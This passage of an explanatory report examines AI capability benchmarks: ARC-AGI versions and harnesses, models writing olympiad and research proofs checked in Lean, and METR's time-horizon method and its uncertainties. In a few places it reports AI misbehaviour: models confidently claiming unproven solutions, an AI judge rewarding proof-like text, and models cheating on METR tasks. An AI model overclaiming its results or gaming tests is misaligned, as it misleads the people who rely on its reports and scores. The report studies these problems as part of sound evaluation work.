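The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, can't keep every puzzle fully secret, because testing a company's model usually means sending the puzzles to the company's computers. The foundation uses a "semi-private" set for these tests. Its competition entries run offline on puzzles that the competitors never see. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, developers report their own scores on public puzzles, and the foundation doesn't check them.

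The first human baseline was also limited. Three people with high IQs worked separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. This shows the puzzles are solvable, but not that a typical person would solve them all. If each of the three had a 70% chance on every puzzle, at least one would succeed on about 97% of them (1 − 0.3³). Chollet said the test needed data from many more people.

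### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview

In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine-learning method could make real progress on ARC. In December 2024 the foundation reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Critics objected that this made comparisons with people, or with models without such practice, unfair.

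Using the training puzzles was within the rules. Chollet's original design gives every test-taker access to them, and he suggested that developers could use them to teach a system the basic concepts. The test used different puzzles, so this was training on the test task rather than contamination. But Chollet also wrote that the training puzzles weren't strictly necessary, and he didn't expect practice on them to help people. If practice helped o3 a lot, its score partly measured that practice. The foundation had no score for the same model without it, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the practice helped. The released o3 is a different model, so its scores can't show this either.

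Very small systems can also do moderately well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to a network with only seven million parameters, which reached about 45%. Vakde trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, for 67 cents, and reports 44% on the public puzzles. These networks had no language or general knowledge, so they learned to solve the puzzles from very little data. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored only 8% and 7%.

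ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best models. On ARC Prize's results page, ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5%.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 24% to 91% in a year

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder for AI. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles for about $0.20 each. Commercial models could cost more to run. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. It also listed a system from the company Poetiq, which made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, at 54% for about $30 per puzzle.

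A year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. The competition result is even stronger evidence of progress, because the competition limited computing power and protected against leaks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles. It therefore couldn't have looked up the answers or memorised them.

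*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how another leading entry works. Several copies of an open model each write a program that should turn the input grids into the outputs, and test it on the examples. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for up to twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a solver might generate candidate programs from the examples and keep the best ones. The main difference is that he expected people to design a special programming language for the puzzles first, whereas a language model can write the programs in an ordinary one.

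### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

Chollet had listed ARC's fixed examples as a weakness, since solving a real problem usually involves trying things and seeing what happens. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal. Suppose pressing a key moves a square, and touching a certain tile changes the square's colour. The player has to discover both facts, guess that the colour matters for opening a door, and plan a route. Later levels add new rules.

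An early preview of ARC-AGI-3 had six games, three of them private. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the preview ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A system could take up to 96,000 actions per game, which left a lot of room for trial and error. The full version puts more weight on efficiency by comparing how many actions systems and people take.

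The first scores were close to zero. A copy of the launch leaderboard on the website Elektrine lists GPT-5.4 at 0.3%, at a cost of $5,200, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.2%, at a cost of $8,900. At the time, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called the benchmark the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence, meaning the ability to explore, set goals and act in unfamiliar settings. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

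That score depends on the harness. In the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses conversations that grow too long, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The table combines the foundation's results with the Standard scores Faisal reports.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
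|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 leads with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads without it.

The costs are harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for that earlier model at several levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest. More reasoning per move made the whole run cheaper because the model needed fewer moves. ARC Prize treats low cost as a sign of intelligence, but a price cut would make a model cheaper without making it learn faster. Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information.

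### Practice puzzles and purpose-built systems

AI systems came to score well on each version after developers had time to work on it, which raises the suspicion that developers trained them for the test. The foundation shares this concern, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even carefully made puzzle sets become open to overfitting (learning features of a test that don't carry over to anything else) as developers produce training data aimed at them. Chollet wanted a test for which nobody could generate unlimited practice material, but developers can now train on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles.

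In Chollet's terms, this kind of practice can raise a score while lowering the intelligence it represents. The system in the earlier example had P = 0.1, E = 0.2 and a result of 2. If practice puzzles raised its starting knowledge to P = 0.7, the result would fall to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, even if it solved more puzzles. D would probably fall as well, because less of the solution would be new to it. Training on unrelated text would make little difference, since P includes only relevant knowledge. By this definition, a language model's enormous training set lowers its intelligence only to the extent that the data resembled the test.

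Skill at the grid puzzles doesn't always carry over to the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 2.6% and 72.4%. Some of that gap may come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Tripling Inkling's score would still leave it below 8%. The games also require memory and exploration, so Inkling's low score doesn't prove that it had overfitted to the grids, but it does show that a high ARC-AGI-2 score is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

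A related complaint is that people build special systems around the models and so do part of the adapting themselves. Knowledge that a developer builds in counts towards P, and Frieder attributes the entry's results to many separate design and training choices. But the amount of help varies. Frieder's agent for the games has no training on the test games, and learns each game by testing guesses and recording which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Tufa Labs, which won an earlier milestone prize, kept its system simple and told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made its results worse. It credited its success to better models and the ability to use images.

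The Provider Adapter lets a model remember its own reasoning, as people do when they play, rather than giving it tricks for particular games. Without the adapter, OpenAI's scores still rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, so better harnesses can't explain most of that improvement.

### Seeing the grid

Some failures may have come from the format of the puzzles. A language model often gets a grid as rows of numbers, so in a grid 20 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 20 numbers apart in the text. A person sees a vertical line at once, while the model has to reconstruct it. The model could fail a puzzle because it misread the shapes, even if it could have worked out the rule.

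Tufa Labs' gains from images support this objection, but being able to process images isn't enough. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a vision-language model, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra succeeded partly by moving away from pictures. The foundation found that it turned the games into short logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking changes.

The awkward format puts models at a disadvantage, so it is a good reason to be cautious about early failures but not to doubt later successes. Nobody separated errors of perception from errors of reasoning in the early scores.

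### A test chosen to be hard for AI

The foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). When models solve one version, the foundation makes another. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap" by requiring models to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

If designers choose tasks because current models fail them, low scores at launch are almost inevitable, however capable the models are in other ways. The same method could make people look unintelligent. Chollet mentions multiplying ten-digit numbers as something human minds are badly suited to, and a pocket calculator would outscore people on a test made of such tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already helped to settle a long-standing mathematical conjecture when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so the low score clearly did not measure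 its general ability.

The foundation replies that it never meant to measure everything a model can do. It wants to find what people can learn easily and machines still can't, and to measure that gap. This aim is useful to researchers, and it has worked. The near-zero scores in March pointed to a real weakness in how models explored and remembered, which developers then reduced. But someone who reads a new version's scores as a summary of AI progress will underestimate that progress each time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, put language models below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 in March 2026. Because they also scored high on MMLU, it inferred that knowledge and reasoning on new problems were independent. The foundation had confirmed a score of 37.6% three months earlier, and several models now do very well on both tests.

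These results don't refute Chollet's original claim that skill and intelligence are different, but they weaken his 2019 prediction that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, couldn't meaningfully approach ARC. The systems that have since solved it are built around such networks, although most also reason at length or write and test programs.

### How much a high score shows

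A high score on hidden puzzles is strong evidence that a model can infer an unstated rule from a few examples, and the offline competition makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. ARC-AGI-3 also tests how quickly a model learns. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person in the foundation's tests. Counting actions is much closer to Chollet's definition than the percentage of puzzles solved, because it measures how much experience of a game the model needed.

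The number of actions still covers only part of the formula. It roughly indicates E, the experience gained during the task, but not P, what the model already knew about games like these. People also bring years of experience to a game, and Chollet's aim of using only innate knowledge is hard to achieve in practice. Nobody can yet say whether GPT-6 Astra or the median player learned more efficiently from all their previous experience.

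The puzzles may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test could measure aptitude for one type of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet admitted that nobody had established the test's validity. He proposed checking whether systems that solved ARC were also useful at other tasks, but no such systems existed until 2024. The foundation now argues that ARC-AGI-3 and AI's recent mathematical proofs require the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration. That is plausible, but the models that solve the games are also larger and better trained in other ways, so their success at other tasks doesn't show that the games measure the abilities that caused it.

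## Mathematics without an answer key

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its puzzles' answers secret, but they could still leak. An unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer, so a model that solves one can't have memorised the solution. In early 2025 this test would have been pointless, because most models couldn't write the proofs expected of strong high-school students.

### Right answers without proofs

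Most mathematical benchmarks check only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by guessing or by faulty reasoning. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on writing full proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for students who have done well on exams such as AIME.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

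(1/(n + 1)) × Σ C(n, i)^k

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. The sum runs from i = 0 to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for the first four values of k. Anyone who tries a few cases will soon guess that the answer is all even k. That is correct, and a final-answer test would give it full marks. The hard part is proving that even k works for every n.

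Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each problem out of seven, using a marking scheme they had built from solutions they had checked.

Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, even though leading models were matching top students on contests graded only on the final answer. Those seven models produced 168 solutions, and only one earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 30%. The models made unjustified leaps or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always continue. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas students usually know when they haven't.

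Petrov and colleagues also tried using AI judges, which had the marking scheme and a correct proof. The table shows average marks out of 42.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

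When o3-mini graded proofs, it gave its own failed attempts about as many marks as Gemini's much better ones. It often gave marks to text that only looked like a proof.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning", and suggested that existing training methods might not be enough to change that. The first conclusion was fair for the models they tested. But some of the mistakes looked like habits from training on final answers, and such habits are easier to correct than an inability to reason. In that kind of training, developers usually tell a model to put its answer in a box. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even values of k satisfy the problem above, then boxed only the number 2.

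### Gold medals four months later

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the world's best high-school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42.

Those systems weren't available to the public, so the jump from the USAMO results comes partly from comparing released models with unreleased ones. But it does show that some language models could write olympiad proofs.

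The mathematician Daniel Litt thought the result immensely impressive but warned against reading too much into it. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, but one arrived 16 months later.

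### New problems with old twins

MathArena, a project by several of the researchers behind *Proof or Bluff?*, tests models on contest problems as soon as they come out. A model that finished training before then can't have trained on those exact problems, but it may have trained on very similar ones.

The 2025 AIME, for example, asked for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is greater than 9, it can only be 21 or 49, so the answer is 70. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found nearly the same question on Quora, a question-and-answer website. People have long written contest problems, and short ones like this are especially likely to have been used before.

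This kind of test also works only once for each contest, because later models can train on the published solutions. Three of the four best models in Petrov and colleagues' study came out after the USAMO problems were public. If the problems or solutions leaked into their training data, it didn't help them much, since all three scored zero on the second problem.

### When is a problem open?

Research questions are less likely to have a near-duplicate in a model's training data. In February 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) described a project called First Proof as a real test of the models. A group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. That prevented memorisation, but specialists still had to read and judge the proofs. OpenAI first thought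 that six of its model's answers were probably right, then decided that one of those was wrong.

Other tests used problems that nobody was known to have solved. Howlett describes a website that lists 1,179 conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about. This literature search was useful, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

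Even careful checking can miss an old result. After an AI solved problem 281, which dates from 1980, mathematicians found that it could also be solved with an older theorem, whose only known appearance in print was on three pages of a 1966 book. The theorem didn't seem to be online, so the model probably hadn't copied it, but the problem was easier than people would expect of an open problem.

That explanation is much less plausible for the results that followed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of n dots can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. The model showed that the number can exceed n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ above zero. According to the forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be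 0.014. Many experts had worked on this question, so they would very likely have noticed a published solution.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after starting from a smooth flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

The announcement led to a dispute, which Willison (2026) explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems, and *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, reports that they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Useful unpublished ideas about an open problem can leak even though there is no answer to leak. A model that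 benefited from such ideas would have solved a somewhat easier problem than it seemed to.

### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI wrote out its full Navier–Stokes result in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck every step by hand.

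Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They define a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. If the two numbers are m = a + a and n = b + b, they need to find an r for m + n. They choose r = a + b and rearrange a + a + b + b into (a + b) + (a + b). Lean checks that each rearrangement follows from a definition, a basic rule or something already proved. If they had chosen r = a, Lean would have rejected the proof.

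Checking proofs in Lean keeps their presentation from affecting the result. In the USAMO proofs, o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial", but Lean won't accept a step because its author sounds sure, writes elegantly or at length, or is famous. A person can tell Lean to skip a step or assume something extra, but Lean can list every assumption behind a finished theorem.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is original. A model could translate a published proof into Lean and the translation would pass, so the evidence that a model couldn't have copied its proof has to come from the problem's history.

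Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people also still have to check that the theorem in Lean matches its author's claim. If someone had defined "even" wrongly, Lean would check a proof about the wrong numbers. For the Riemann hypothesis, an independent formal statement already existed in Lean's standard library, Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof.

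### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while a standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the formula's error is less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

which is about 550 when x is a million. Computers had checked enormous numbers of cases, but no amount of checking could settle infinitely many. As late as August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related question about primes, but that neither people nor AI had got any closer to the hypothesis itself.

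On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several different proof-checking programs had accepted every step. One program could have a bug, but several are unlikely to share the same one.

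Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Nobody could have accepted this proof because of its style. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

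The proof is very strong evidence of what a model can do with an expert, but it is less clear how much the model could have done alone. Williams's headline credits a mathematician, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the work began in a simpler setting, and Alpöge steered it towards one in which two ideas looked likely to combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years without such help, so Claude's part was probably essential, and Alpöge's may have been too. Someone could test whether the model needed Alpöge's expertise by giving it to less expert users, or by having it work on comparable problems without guidance.

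### What the successes leave out

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the 372 mathematical papers that OpenAI released at once in October 2026. We can't calculate how often the model succeeds from the number of papers without knowing how many attempts it made. Its success rate would be about 74% if it made 500 attempts, but less than 1% if it made 50,000.

Reporting only the successes is less misleading in mathematics than on Chatbot Arena, where the best of many variants may rank highly partly through luck. A valid proof remains valid even if it was the only success in a thousand attempts. Published results are therefore good evidence of the most a model can do, but poor evidence of how it will do on the next problem. Failures also matter less in mathematics than in most work, because a computer can reject the bad proofs.

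The same ease of checking lets developers use a proof checker to reward a model during training, so it can practise on a huge number of problems without people marking its work. They can't do this for a business plan or a history essay. Models may therefore improve much faster in mathematics than in other areas.

Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are a by-product. One of OpenAI's results is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool for analysing signals. It replaces a factor of log n in the running time with (log n)^0.9999999999999, which saves less than one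 part in a trillion even for a billion data points. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but thinks the ideas in these papers would lead to practical advances once people understood them.

These are good reasons not to call mathematics finished, but weaker reasons to doubt that the models can reason. Most professional mathematicians never start a new field either, and people don't take that as evidence that they can't reason.

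### Ruthenis's forecasts

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis predicted that letting models reason for much longer wouldn't lead to "math being solved", and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. The second prediction was right about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems but doesn't fit the 2026 results, which outsiders could check. Ruthenis also mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 but allowed that it might take years, a range too wide to score.

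AI hasn't solved mathematics in the sense of being able to settle any conjecture, but it has come much closer than Ruthenis expected. This matters because Ruthenis admitted that solved mathematics might invalidate the other predictions.

A later LessWrong post, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (October 2025 or earlier, apparently by Ruthenis), argues that language models could automate formal mathematics without having general intelligence. A person can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and knows a limited number of theorems, so solving a hard problem often requires inventing something. A model can hold far more material at once and may recall an obscure theorem that solves the problem. The post still gives an 80% chance to outcomes in which current methods fall short of general intelligence and have underwhelming effects.

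The post came out before the major proofs, so this wasn't an excuse made after the event. It also anticipated Ord's distinction between proving theorems and inventing new ideas. But it gave up the clearest test in the original forecast. If automated mathematics is compatible with every scenario, no proof, however difficult, counts against the view that these models lack general intelligence. Someone who holds that view now needs to name another result that would count against it.

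In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who keep replacing one test with another whenever AI passes. This criticism is fair for anyone who once treated a Millennium Prize Problem as a decisive test. It applies less to Ruthenis's prediction that training with checkable rewards wouldn't carry over well to subjects where checking is hard, because proofs don't test that prediction. Ruthenis also expected slower progress, but so did most forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most had made this mistake over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) were furthest off.

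### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel drew a much bolder conclusion from the mathematical results. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was "moderately bearish in the short term", partly because developers still had to train models on one office skill after another. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

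Patel had several reasons, including evidence that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic, but rapid progress in mathematics was a major one. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school contest problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point about the lack of new questions and fields, but argues that it supports the opposite conclusion, since the models achieved all this without them.

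Patel thinks mathematicians mainly want new concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, so trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. He doesn't think current models can do every office job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

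The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking results. Lean can reject a bad proof without an experiment, but testing a new training method may take a lot of computing power. The result is often a benchmark score, which can rise without a matching rise in ability. An automated researcher would have to notice when that happens, which human researchers have often failed to do.

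## METR's time horizon and the gap between test tasks and ordinary work

METR uses the time horizon to measure how big a job an AI model can handle. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

### Turning passes and failures into hours

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading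 strategies by a factor of 30.

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent more than 2,500 hours attempting most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks.

Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. A computer fits an S-shaped curve to the results,

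p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The computer picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. On a two-hour task t/h is 1, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. On a 30-minute task t/h is 0.25, and the chance is 1/1.25, or 80%. This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In general,

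80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The table compares this model with another that has the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve.

| Task length | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The second model does better on very long tasks, but its 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes. A user who can check the work and discard failures might prefer it, but it would not suit one who needs dependable help with short jobs. In the 2025 results, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

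A model can always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where running it again would help.

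### A trend that depends on the tasks

In the original results, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the test in January to use 228 tasks. METR dropped or changed some old tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat on them. With the new set, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models were the same, so most of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

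The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 was probably within this easier range.

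The estimates for the strongest models are the least certain. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that passing more short tasks can lower a model's estimate. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to nine hours, because the extra passes would have made the fitted curve steeper and lowered its predictions for long tasks.

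Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks about improving a program's performance, and Opus 4.6 was also good at other tasks of that kind. Contamination could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

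The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

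### A forecast overtaken in weeks

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to forecast the best model's horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

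Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She was more persuaded by the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. The new forecast also fits a fast version of METR's trend. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 59 hours in ten months if it doubled every 131 days, and about 125 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

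Cotra expected METR to have trouble writing tasks hard enough to check this, and it has. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Cheating later made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon even harder to measure.

Time horizons may also become less informative when they are very long. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but they can often split a month-long software project into shorter pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suggests that if a model could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of copies might keep making progress on projects of almost any size. But Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to see the whole might take two months.

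### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, which is their main weakness. They have complete instructions and a clear definition of success that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that are harder to score. METR also expects time horizons in other fields to differ from those in software, and to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

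Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on the messier and less messy tasks, which is some evidence that the trend applies beyond the tidiest tasks. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so this can't show how models do on tasks that can't be scored that way.

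The researchers also tested AI agents on a small set of real coding jobs from METR's own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted by the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted by the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work for a contractor new to the code, which a maintainer might finish in seven to 24 minutes.

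A program can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce acceptable work about 40% of the time. Maintainers also reject fixes written by people, so the rejection rate should be compared with a human baseline. A model might also correct many of these faults after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. But the finding is consistent with METR's own follow-up work, in which agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores.

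### Tasks that need judgement

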